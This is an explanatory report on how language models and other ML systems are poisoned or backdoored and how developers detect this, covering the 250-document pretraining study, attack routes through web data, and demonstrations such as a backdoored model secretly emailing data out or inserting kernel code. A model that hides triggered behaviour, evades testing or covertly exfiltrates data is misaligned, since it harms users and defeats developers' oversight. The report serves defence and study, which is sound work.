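# Checking how AI models are trained and tested before deployment: detecting poisoned data and backdoors

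## What is a poisoned or backdoored model, and how does one come about?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs fit the training data. Anyone who can change the data can therefore change the behaviour without touching the training code. Data poisoning means putting examples into the training data to change what the model learns. Sometimes the result is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that the model shows only under a particular condition. A backdoored model otherwise works as its developer expects, so it can pass ordinary tests.

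Attackers mainly corrupt a model through its training data, though an attacker with enough access can also alter the training process or replace the finished model file. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) treat all of these as attacks on integrity, a term from information security for keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted. They argue that integrity has had less attention than keeping AI systems secret or running.

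### From web page to product

Suppose a company does all the work of building a language model that answers questions about household repairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides such a project into data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, and release, followed by monitoring and updates. In practice the stages overlap, and sometimes different organisations carry out different stages.

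The company begins by gathering text, much of it from the web, and filtering out duplicates and harmful material. Anyone who publishes a web page could therefore contribute to the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to exploit this. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and if the registration of a listed domain lapses, its next owner controls what later downloaders receive from it. Other datasets copy sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, on a predictable schedule, so an edit made just before a copy can stay in the dataset even if it is soon reverted. Neither method involves breaking into the developer's computers. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, adds that data can also be poisoned after publication by suppliers, insiders, or intruders who alter it in transit or in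 storage.

Pretraining comes next. Over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across billions or trillions of examples. Only employees and the operators of the computers can access the run, including its code, settings and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). A web page planted by an outsider can influence the model at this stage, but the outsider can no longer intervene. Banerjee and Aarne call planting text in this way "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot know whether the text will survive filtering, enter the training set or have the intended effect.

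In post-training, the company shapes the model with smaller, chosen datasets, first using written examples of good answers and then rewards based on people's preferences between answers. Outsiders have much less access to this stage. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that attacks on later stages assume access that an ordinary web publisher lacks. An insider can also read the company's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less carefully than web text.

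The boundary is not strict, however, because ratings that users give to a chatbot's answers may be used in later training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also points out that developers may collect post-training data from many people, so the group of "insiders" can be large. Later training stages also do not reliably remove backdoors planted in earlier ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies different attackers poisoning successive stages, and finds that preference training deactivated backdoors from the fine-tuning stage but did not eliminate them.

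The company then tests the model on a held-out test set, meaning examples it kept out of training. Whoever writes or stores the tests can influence what they reveal. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists evaluation benchmarks, training data and monitoring logs among the things an attacker can poison. A corrupted test can cause the company to miss a backdoor, although it does not create one.

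Packaging turns the trained model into files. These include the weights, a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads, the code that runs the model, and sometimes adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights. Anyone who uploads, hosts or replaces these files can change them. Crude changes to weights, such as setting many of them to zero, are fairly easy to spot. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the genuine one. They favour signing the files as a defence.

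Finally, the company combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, content filters and web access, to make a product. If the company keeps training the model on what users type or click after release, users could supply poisoned data. A web page that misleads the product while it is answering a question is a separate problem, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

Few companies do all of this themselves. Many download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. They therefore inherit the effects of any tampering that occurred during its earlier training. According to NIST, researchers have shown that backdoors in a pretrained model can persist through a later user's fine-tuning and even through additional safety training.

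### The definition

A trigger is the word, pattern, topic or situation that activates a backdoor. The target behaviour is what the model does once the trigger is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, combine the two in a formal definition. On their account a backdoored language model follows a conditional policy, a rule with one set of output probabilities for inputs that contain the trigger and another for inputs that do not:

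p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x), if the trigger T is in x

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x), if the trigger T is not in x

Here x is the input, y is a possible output, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when it receives x. The baseline distribution pᵇ describes the model's normal behaviour, and pᵗ describes the target behaviour. The same set of weights produces both behaviours.

Suppose the household-repair model has learned to reply "The tide is out" whenever a question contains the word "marmalade". A question about a dripping tap gets sensible advice about washers, worded slightly differently each time, because the reply is drawn from pᵇ. A question about getting marmalade out of a carpet almost always gets "The tide is out", because pᵗ puts nearly all its probability on that sentence. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. If a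 tester sends 200 questions containing "marmalade" and 190 of them produce the sentence, the rate is 95%.

A fixed reply is the simplest case. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code when the trigger was present, and for those models pᵗ covers a wide range of outputs that still depend on the request. The sharp line between "in x" and "not in x" is also an idealisation, because in several of their models a fragment of the trigger was often enough to set off the behaviour.

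The formula leaves out intent. A model that answers in French when someone writes to it in French also has a conditional policy, but that isn't a backdoor. With a backdoor, the developer neither wanted the condition nor knows about it, and the weights don't record what the developer wanted. NIST cites a related result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Any detection method therefore has to assume something about what backdoors look like, and it can miss those that look different.

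### Malicious code, lower quality and honest mistakes

People often use "poisoned model" for several problems that call for different checks. One is ordinary malware. As Microsoft explained when it published the research by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model file attacks the computer, and it can run as soon as someone loads the file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports real cases from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. In one case, the file contained a reverse shell, a program that gives a remote attacker control of the machine. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the report.

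A backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code. The weights are ordinary numbers, and the computer does the same arithmetic as usual but produces a wrong answer. Malware scanners look for suspicious code, so a clean scan is no evidence about what the model has learned.

Poisoning can also make a model perform worse overall. NIST calls this availability poisoning. In its example, attackers fed spam filters junk mail full of words from legitimate messages until the filters began to block legitimate mail. Standard measures of performance usually reveal this damage because it affects ordinary inputs. Sources use different terms for these attacks. Banerjee and Aarne, like OWASP, call general damage "sabotage". OWASP uses "targeted" poisoning as another name for a backdoor, while NIST reserves "targeted" for attacks that change the model's answer on a few chosen inputs and need no trigger.

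The last possibility is that nobody attacked the model. If every training document mentioning a certain brand of boiler came from one website with the wrong pressure settings, the model would give bad advice about that brand and good advice about the rest. From the outside, this would look much like a backdoor. Microsoft warns that "benign failures" can produce backdoor-like behaviour. In a mixed case, a developer unknowingly includes data that someone else poisoned. OWASP treats accidental falsehoods in training data as outside the scope of security. That is reasonable for deciding whom to investigate, but a wrong pressure setting is just as dangerous to the boiler's user whether or not someone planted it.

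### Why a good test score is compatible with a backdoor

Researchers studied poisoning well before large language models existed. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the earliest attacks to 2006–2010. These attacks targeted systems that generated malware signatures, filtered spam or detected anomalies in network traffic. The backdoor in its present form came from work on image classifiers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a model, or downloads one, and accepts the model if it scores well on a private test set.

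The main experiment in "BadNets" used a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs. The researchers copied training photographs, edited a sticker about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then added the copies to the training data. They made three such models, each with a different sticker, and compared them with one trained only on the original photographs.

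| Model | Average accuracy on clean images | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The model with the flower trigger scored slightly higher than the clean one. To check that the backdoor also worked on unedited images, Gu and colleagues put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

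The arithmetic explains how both columns can be high. If a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger, then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on clean inputs + q × accuracy on triggered inputs

A developer who does not know the trigger collects test inputs from ordinary use, where q is zero or close to it. The second term is then negligible, so the score reflects almost only the model's performance on clean inputs. Even if one test input in 10,000 contained the trigger and the model failed on all of those, the score would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points. Collecting more ordinary test data does not help, because q stays the same.

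A network can also carry a backdoor without losing much of its normal ability. Gu and colleagues suggest imagining two networks, one that does the normal task and one that detects the trigger and overrides the answer. Training can fit both functions into a single network with the usual architecture. In the traffic-sign models, they found groups of artificial neurons that became active only when a sticker was present.

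The model with the bomb trigger had an accuracy of 76.3% on clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honest model, but its average accuracy hid this gap. A developer who had an honest model for comparison and checked each type of sign separately could have noticed it, but someone who had bought the model would have seen only a passable average.

Gu and colleagues also retrained the later layers of a backdoored network on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as a customer adapting a downloaded model might do. The retrained model's accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% for a model retrained from a clean network. When the sticker was present, accuracy fell to 61.6%. Retraining on clean data had weakened the backdoor's effect but not removed it.

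### What a developer can inspect

Checking training data, a training run or a finished model requires access to it. Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs the model files, so it cannot check a model that is available only through an interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of the most advanced models often disclose little about their training data, so customers usually cannot get this information by asking. Customers who use a model through an interface also rely on the provider to tell them when it changes, and OWASP lists silent model updates as a risk.

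| What there is to inspect | Developer who trains from scratch | Developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model | Developer who calls a model over an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Yes, though far too much to read | Usually not | No |
| Post-training data | Yes | Only the data the developer adds | No |
| Training run and checkpoints | Yes | Only the developer's own fine-tuning run | No |
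| Weights and other model files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answers to chosen inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the model has changed since the last test | Yes, by comparing files | Yes, by comparing files | Only from the provider's notices or from changed answers |

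## How little poisoned data is enough, and has it happened outside experiments?

The risk from planted text depends partly on how much of it an attacker needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needed about the same number of documents at every model size tested. The research group came mainly from Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had expressed the amount as a percentage. Pretraining experiments from 2024, for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data. If attackers did need a fixed percentage, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the same percentage comes to more documents.

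### The 250-document experiment

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), and each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended for using computing power efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. This made 24 combinations, and they trained each one three times with different random seeds because training runs vary by chance.

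Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Anthropic says the group chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

Their measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of the N tokens in a piece of text, each given the tokens before it, then

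perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N))

Text in which every token has a 1 in 50 chance has a perplexity of 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

None of the models trained with 100 poisoned documents reliably learned the backdoor. With 250 documents, models of every size learned it, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, the final increase was about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the four sizes were hard to tell apart. The failures at 100 documents are not very reassuring, because the charts show the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models starting to respond to the trigger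 after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 100-document runs may have stopped just before the models learned the backdoor.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with the number of documents of the same length that an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
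|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so the group also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining with poisoned text mixed in. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Again, how often the attack worked depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

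Souly and colleagues then gave one poisoned Pythia model eight standard tests of language and reasoning. Its scores were all within one percentage point of the clean model's. Gu and colleagues had found the same pattern with traffic signs.

### Fine-tuning, and what clean training did afterwards

Fine-tuning let the researchers test a more dangerous behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. One version, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of the triggered requests and refused all the requests without a trigger. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would usually have seen normal behaviour.

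Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples that the attack required. The group fitted an equation to the results, in which n is the size of the whole dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to the equation, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations would fit the data about as well, so these figures describe the trend within the range they tested but are not a basis for predictions outside it.

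They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had a much bigger effect. When they cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples required rose from 20 to 90. The number required is therefore "near-constant" only with respect to the amount of clean data, and there is no universal number of poisoned documents below which a model is safe.

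Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia models, they faded slowly over at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining. Attack success rates all started near 100% but fell at different speeds, and one backdoor that weakened faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three runs to compare and drew no general conclusion from them. Fine-tuning was more effective. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples first and followed them with up to 100,000 clean ones, Llama's attack success rate dropped almost to zero.

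The group also imitated safety training by taking models that had learned to switch to German and training them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's attack success rate to below 30%, and the same treatment brought Pythia's close to zero. This is a reasonable test of how safety training would affect a backdoor that switches off refusals, because safety training already targets refusals. It is weaker evidence about backdoors that trigger behaviour no developer would think to train against. Other researchers have found backdoors that survived safety training, especially in larger models, and Souly and colleagues regard whether backdoors survive it as an open question.

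### Why the number matters more than the percentage

In these experiments, more clean data did not weaken the poison's effect, even though it lowered the percentage of poisoned documents. It also made those documents harder to find.

Suppose the documents used to train the 13-billion-parameter model had an average length of 1,000 tokens. There would be about 260 million of them. If staff read 10,000 chosen at random, their chance of coming across at least one of the 250 poisoned documents would be

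1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

To have an even chance of finding at least one poisoned document, they would have to read about 720,000 documents. If the dataset were ten times larger, they would have to read over seven million, while the attacker's work would stay the same. Percentages can mislead in contracts too. A supplier who promised that 99.99% of these documents were clean could still deliver 26,000 poisoned ones, about a hundred times as many as the attack required.

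A bigger dataset also draws on more websites, which gives attackers more places to plant text. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow.

Even so, Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first. The developer can inspect the dataset and the trained model later, using methods the attacker may not have known about, and can screen the data again years afterwards if they keep it. Anthropic adds that attackers are limited less by the number of documents they need than by the difficulty of getting any particular page into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make it longer. The backdoor then has to survive post-training.

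The argument holds for a developer who has the data and checks it. It is much weaker for a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model, because that company also acts after the attacker but usually has no pretraining data to inspect. Neither the developer nor the company learns what the trigger is just by acting second.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers did not carry out a complete attack. They put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether planted web pages would survive a developer's filters. They also did not follow a backdoor from pretraining through realistic post-training.

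The main result concerns a harmless behaviour that is easy to learn. According to Anthropic, earlier work had found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safeguards. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that he worried about a model that drops its safety training when it detects a particular sequence of words. The Llama experiments produced this kind of behaviour, but the attack required the ability to write directly into the fine-tuning data. It is not known whether 250 web pages in the pretraining data could do the same.

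The study is also limited in scale. Its largest model, with 13 billion parameters, is far smaller than today's leading models. Developers now often train on much more than 20 tokens per parameter, but the study went only up to 40, and only for its two smallest model sizes. In earlier fine-tuning experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters, which Souly and colleagues cite, researchers concluded that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. That fits the trend but does not replace a pretraining experiment at that scale.

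The original experiment was still the usual reference more than a year later. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), a December 2026 feature for business readers, relies on it to claim that 250 documents are enough to backdoor a language model. The number is correct for the setting the researchers tested, but it does not establish a safety threshold or prove that 250 pages would compromise a current commercial model.

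### Can outsiders get text into the training data?

The clearest evidence that they can is older than the 250-document study. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, described the lapsed-domain and Wikipedia routes explained earlier and calculated their cost. For $60, the researchers could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images with captions. That small percentage amounts to about 40,000 images.

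They argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in a copy of Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues calculate that this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset typical of those used to train language models. That is more than 1,500 times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in the largest model's training data, so even a very inefficient version of the attack would insert more than enough poisoned text.

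Carlini and colleagues notified the datasets' maintainers and recommended inexpensive fixes. If a dataset's publisher supplies a hash for each listed file, anyone who downloads the files later can reject those that have changed. Wikipedia's copies are safer if nobody can predict when a given page will be copied, or if volunteers have time to revert bad edits first. These measures make both routes harder to use where maintainers adopt them. They don't help if a page was already poisoned when the crawler first visited it, and a developer who collects fresh text from the web has no earlier hash to compare it with.

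### Incidents and demonstrations

Poisoning has happened outside laboratories in older systems, such as the spam filters in NIST's example. There is much less evidence of real attacks on language models.

The reported case that most resembles web poisoning involves DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. By this account, someone seeded public repositories with text designed to subvert language models, the text ended up in DeepSeek's training data, and R1 later responded to it. That would count as an incident, but DeepSeek published R1's weights without its training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that R1 trained on the planted text. Even if it did, the text may not have caused the behaviour. Prompts of this kind can subvert many models that have never seen them before, and a chatbot with web search might simply have read the page while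 answering. Souly and colleagues controlled all the training data and planted the trigger themselves, so they could compare the same model's output with and without it. Nobody outside DeepSeek can do that for R1, so the case is plausible but unproven, and only weak evidence.

*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an article by the software security company Semgrep, takes a similar view. As of July 2026, it found "no public evidence" that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. Semgrep benefits commercially from concern about poisoning, which makes the admission more credible. But this is one company's judgement, and a working backdoor would leave little public evidence. The article also cites the 250-document study as showing that poisoning in pretraining can produce "persistent" behaviours. This overstates the result, because the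 backdoors faded under clean training and imitation safety training.

Demonstrations are more common. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear reported poisoning an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for Semgrep. Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) gives the fullest account. Paxton-Fear first taught a model a new coding style, which it kept using even when told to go back. After ten more examples, the model regularly produced code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The flaw also appeared in response to new requests and on unfamiliar subjects. She found larger models easier to change than smaller ones.

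This is good evidence that tampering with a downloaded model is easy, but weaker evidence about hidden behaviour. Antipov gives neither a success rate nor a trigger, and an ordinary code review could catch a flaw that appears across many kinds of request. Many articles reported the same demonstration, including *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026), but they do not confirm it independently.

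AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a better-hidden example. One person trained open-weight models to insert a potentially malicious addition whenever they edited the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model on a single graphics processor. The addition appeared in all of the models' kernel edits and in none of the other tasks tested. Because the trigger was editing the kernel, a customer who tested a model only on other software would have found nothing wrong.

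David Kaplan, of the security company Origin, built a model that stole data while working on drug development. According to Antipov, it sent the data out through an e-mail tool without telling the user. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) uses this risk to challenge the common belief that a company is safe if it runs a foreign open-weight model on its own computers. Doing so keeps the company's data away from the model's maker, but it doesn't stop the model from misusing the tools the company has given it.

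In these demonstrations, the person tampering with the model had full control of its weights. Someone with that control can test a backdoor until it works, but then has to get other people to use the model. The low cost of training is not evidence of how often that happens. A stranger who publishes a web page to poison training data doesn't control the weights, but doesn't need to persuade anyone to download a particular file either. Most of the demonstrators work for companies that sell security products or services, and none of them reports a victim.

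Microsoft published two pieces of research on the subject in November 2026. One of them, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026), deals with coding agents, which are models that write and run software with little supervision. It discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints used in post-training "can trigger remote code execution and other malicious activities". Remote code execution means that an attacker can run programs on someone else's computer. This warning is about what could happen and should not be counted as a confirmed attack, but it gives companies a reason to check third-party training material before using it.

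The other piece, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes a demonstration that used no poisoned data. The researchers gave a capable agent model a hidden behaviour by directly editing fewer than ten of its artificial neurons. Screening every training document would not have caught this change, because it happened after training. The researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits.

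The real incidents on model repositories described earlier, including the reverse shell on Hugging Face, involved malicious code in model files. They prove that attackers already use these sites to reach people who download models, but not that anyone has yet used one to spread a backdoor in the weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that the inability to read a model's weights is the wrong thing to worry about, and that users instead lack a trustworthy record of where a model came from, training that others can reproduce, and files that reveal tampering.

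## How can a developer verify where data and models came from?

Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what people have done to it since. The record is useful only if nobody can change it, or the files it describes, without being detected. Developers protect both with hashes, digital signatures and append-only logs.

### How hashes, signatures and logs work

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, converts a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters look just as unrelated. Cryptographers designed the method so that nobody could feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

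A developer computes a file's hash when the file arrives, stores the hash, and computes it again before training. If the two values match, the file hasn't changed since it arrived. This check depends on the stored hash being correct, and an intruder who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash displayed next to it too.

A digital signature links the hash to a person or organisation. The signer creates a pair of related numbers, a private key (sk) that stays secret and a public key (pk) that anyone may have. To sign a file m, the signer's computer calculates

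s = Sign(sk, H(m))

where H(m) is the file's hash and s is the signature. The recipient hashes the file again and runs

Verify(pk, H(m), s)

Checking a file's signature with the signer's public key succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature was made with the matching private key. A successful check proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but that person could be a thief who copied the key. The recipient also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the claimed signer. A certificate provides this through a statement, signed by a trusted organisation, that links the key to a name.

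Signatures alone do not prevent someone from signing a second version and pretending that the first never existed. An append-only log does. In a simple version, each new entry eᵢ receives a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two pieces together. If someone alters the fifth entry, the fifth hash and every later one change. The log's operator could recalculate them all, so outsiders need to keep copies of recent hashes and compare them with the log. Then nobody can remove or rewrite an old entry unnoticed. The log can still contain false entries, because the hashes only show whether an entry has changed, not whether it was true.

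### A manifest for one dataset

A manifest lists each file with its hash and history. Suppose the company with the household-repair model prepares three files for fine-tuning in March 2026. Its manifest might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to a few characters.

| | Repair wiki | Boiler manuals | Practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public wiki, revision 48213 | Data supplier, delivery 17 | A language model, name and version recorded |
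| Date | 3 March, 09:14 UTC | 10 March | 12 March |
| Licence | Creative Commons, share-alike | Commercial contract | Model provider's terms |
| Hash on arrival | 7c1e…90 | b24a…3f | e8d0…17 |
| Transformations | Removed page formatting and duplicates | Converted scans to text | Removed answers that a plumber rejected |
| Hash after processing | 19fb…c2 | 60d5…ea | 5d77…08 |

The company keeps the original files and the scripts that processed them. Anyone who doubts the cleaning of the wiki text can rerun the script on the original and check that the result has the hash 19fb…c2. This works only if the script always gives the same output. An employee then signs the manifest, and the company enters the manifest's hash in a log.

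In April, someone with access to the storage adds 30 poisoned examples to the practice questions. Souly and colleagues' equation gives about that number for an effective attack on a dataset of 1,000. Just before training, a program hashes the three files again. The first two match, but the third now gives a3f0…6b instead of 5d77…08, so the program stops the run. The hash shows which file changed but not which lines, so staff have to compare the file with a stored copy to find them.

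A more careful intruder would also put the new hash in the manifest, but then the signature check would fail. An intruder who had stolen the signing key could sign the altered manifest, but the log would still hold the March version, and the company would see that the file had changed without a recorded reason.

If the examples had already been in the file on 12 March, the company would have hashed and signed a poisoned file, and every later check would have passed. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, because converting a file to another format or fixing a typing error changes its hash.

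### What the security agencies recommend

The US National Security Agency (NSA)'s *AI Data Security* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on protecting AI data. The NSA wrote it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

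The document contains ten practices, several of which concern confidentiality, such as encryption and secure deletion. For provenance, the agencies recommend that developers:

- use authoritative sources where possible, and log the path that data takes through the system in a signed, append-only database
- check hashes whenever data has been in storage or in transit
- have the original data signed, and have each later revision signed by the person who made it
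- process the data on trusted infrastructure, which includes "secure enclaves", isolated areas where other software cannot interfere with a computation.

The agencies want developers to sign both the initial training data and post-training data using methods that could withstand a quantum computer. When someone permanently changes an item, such as by cropping an image, the new version should become a separate entry with the change documented. Developers should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If that check fails, the agencies tell them to abort the training and audit the whole database.

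These recommendations rest on established security practice, and the agencies do not report experiments on how many poisoning attempts the measures stop. They also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference.

Newer guidance from the Australian government's cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025) covers the rest of the supply chain, adding advice on model files, suppliers and bills of materials. The centre published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Agencies from seven other countries support it, and New Zealand's centre distributes it as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ). The guidance is also more explicit about the weakness in the April example, which is that hashes and signatures do not reveal changes made before the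 data was published.

The newer guidance also states that joint reporting "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data. That reporting is the May 2025 document, which describes methods and their costs but identifies no victim, so the statement adds little to the evidence about real attacks.

### Web pages, bought data and synthetic data

An ordinary web address is a poor record of a source, because it leads to whatever the owner publishes there today. A developer needs to record the address of a particular version, where one exists. Wikipedia gives every revision of a page its own permanent address, and code repositories identify each version by a hash. For other pages, the developer has to store a copy, or at least a hash, along with the time of retrieval. If a domain later turns out to have changed owners, the developer can use the retrieval times to separate pages collected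 before the change from those collected afterwards.

For published lists of web images, the NSA guidance supports the hash checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, although these also discard images that changed for innocent reasons. Pages that a developer crawls directly have no earlier hash to compare against, so the guidance suggests using consensus, such as accepting a caption for an image only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to plant the pair on many sites, but the rule would also exclude accurate information that appears on only one site.

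The agencies also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly. A company assembling a small fine-tuning set can realistically follow this advice, but developers of large language models would have to give up much of their pretraining text. For them, the record mainly helps to trace a problem after someone has found it.

NCSC-NZ recommends keeping new data from suppliers on isolated computers and testing it automatically for malicious content and poisoning before moving it to internal systems. The buyer should also digitally sign the data on arrival, so that there is a fixed version to refer to in any later dispute.

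The 2025 guidance advises buyers to seek formal certification that a dataset is free of "known compromised data". This certification has limited value because a supplier who never looked for poisoned data could honestly say they knew of none. More usefully, the guidance also recommends that suppliers describe their filtering methods and provide test results showing how well the filters work.

Checking the source of synthetic data means checking the model that wrote it, much as a developer would check a website or an author. If that model had a backdoor or a strong bias, its answers could teach the same behaviour to a model trained on them. The two models might come from different companies, neither of which knows about the problem. If someone later discovers a backdoor in the model that wrote the data, a developer who recorded which model and version wrote each example can find all the affected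 examples. Without that record, they are hard to separate from the rest of the data.

A useful entry would include the model's exact version, the prompts, the settings, the date and any filtering. For a downloaded model, the hash of its weights identifies the version. For a model used through an interface, the developer has only the provider's version name and the date, and the provider may have changed the model without changing the name.

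### Safe formats and malware scans for downloaded models

The format of a model file determines whether opening it can run a program. The common PyTorch framework loads models using Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that the computer carries out during loading. Attackers have used this to deliver malware such as the reverse shell mentioned earlier. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the weights without executable code. Hugging Face has offered it to the foundation that oversees PyTorch, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. NCSC-NZ recommends formats of this kind wherever possible because they rarely have significant disadvantages. If only a pickle file is available, developers can use a loading option that accepts only weights.

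A safe weights file does not make the accompanying code safe. Some models come with their own scripts, which can run during installation or loading with little user action. An attacker can also hide malicious logic in the structure of the model's computation instead of in its weights.

Scanning is the second defence. Hugging Face checks uploads for malware, dangerous pickle files and exposed passwords or keys, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). The site also uses scanners from outside security companies Protect AI and JFrog.

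These scans catch known patterns, but determined attackers get around them. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research that found malicious model files continued to reach popular sharing sites without being flagged.

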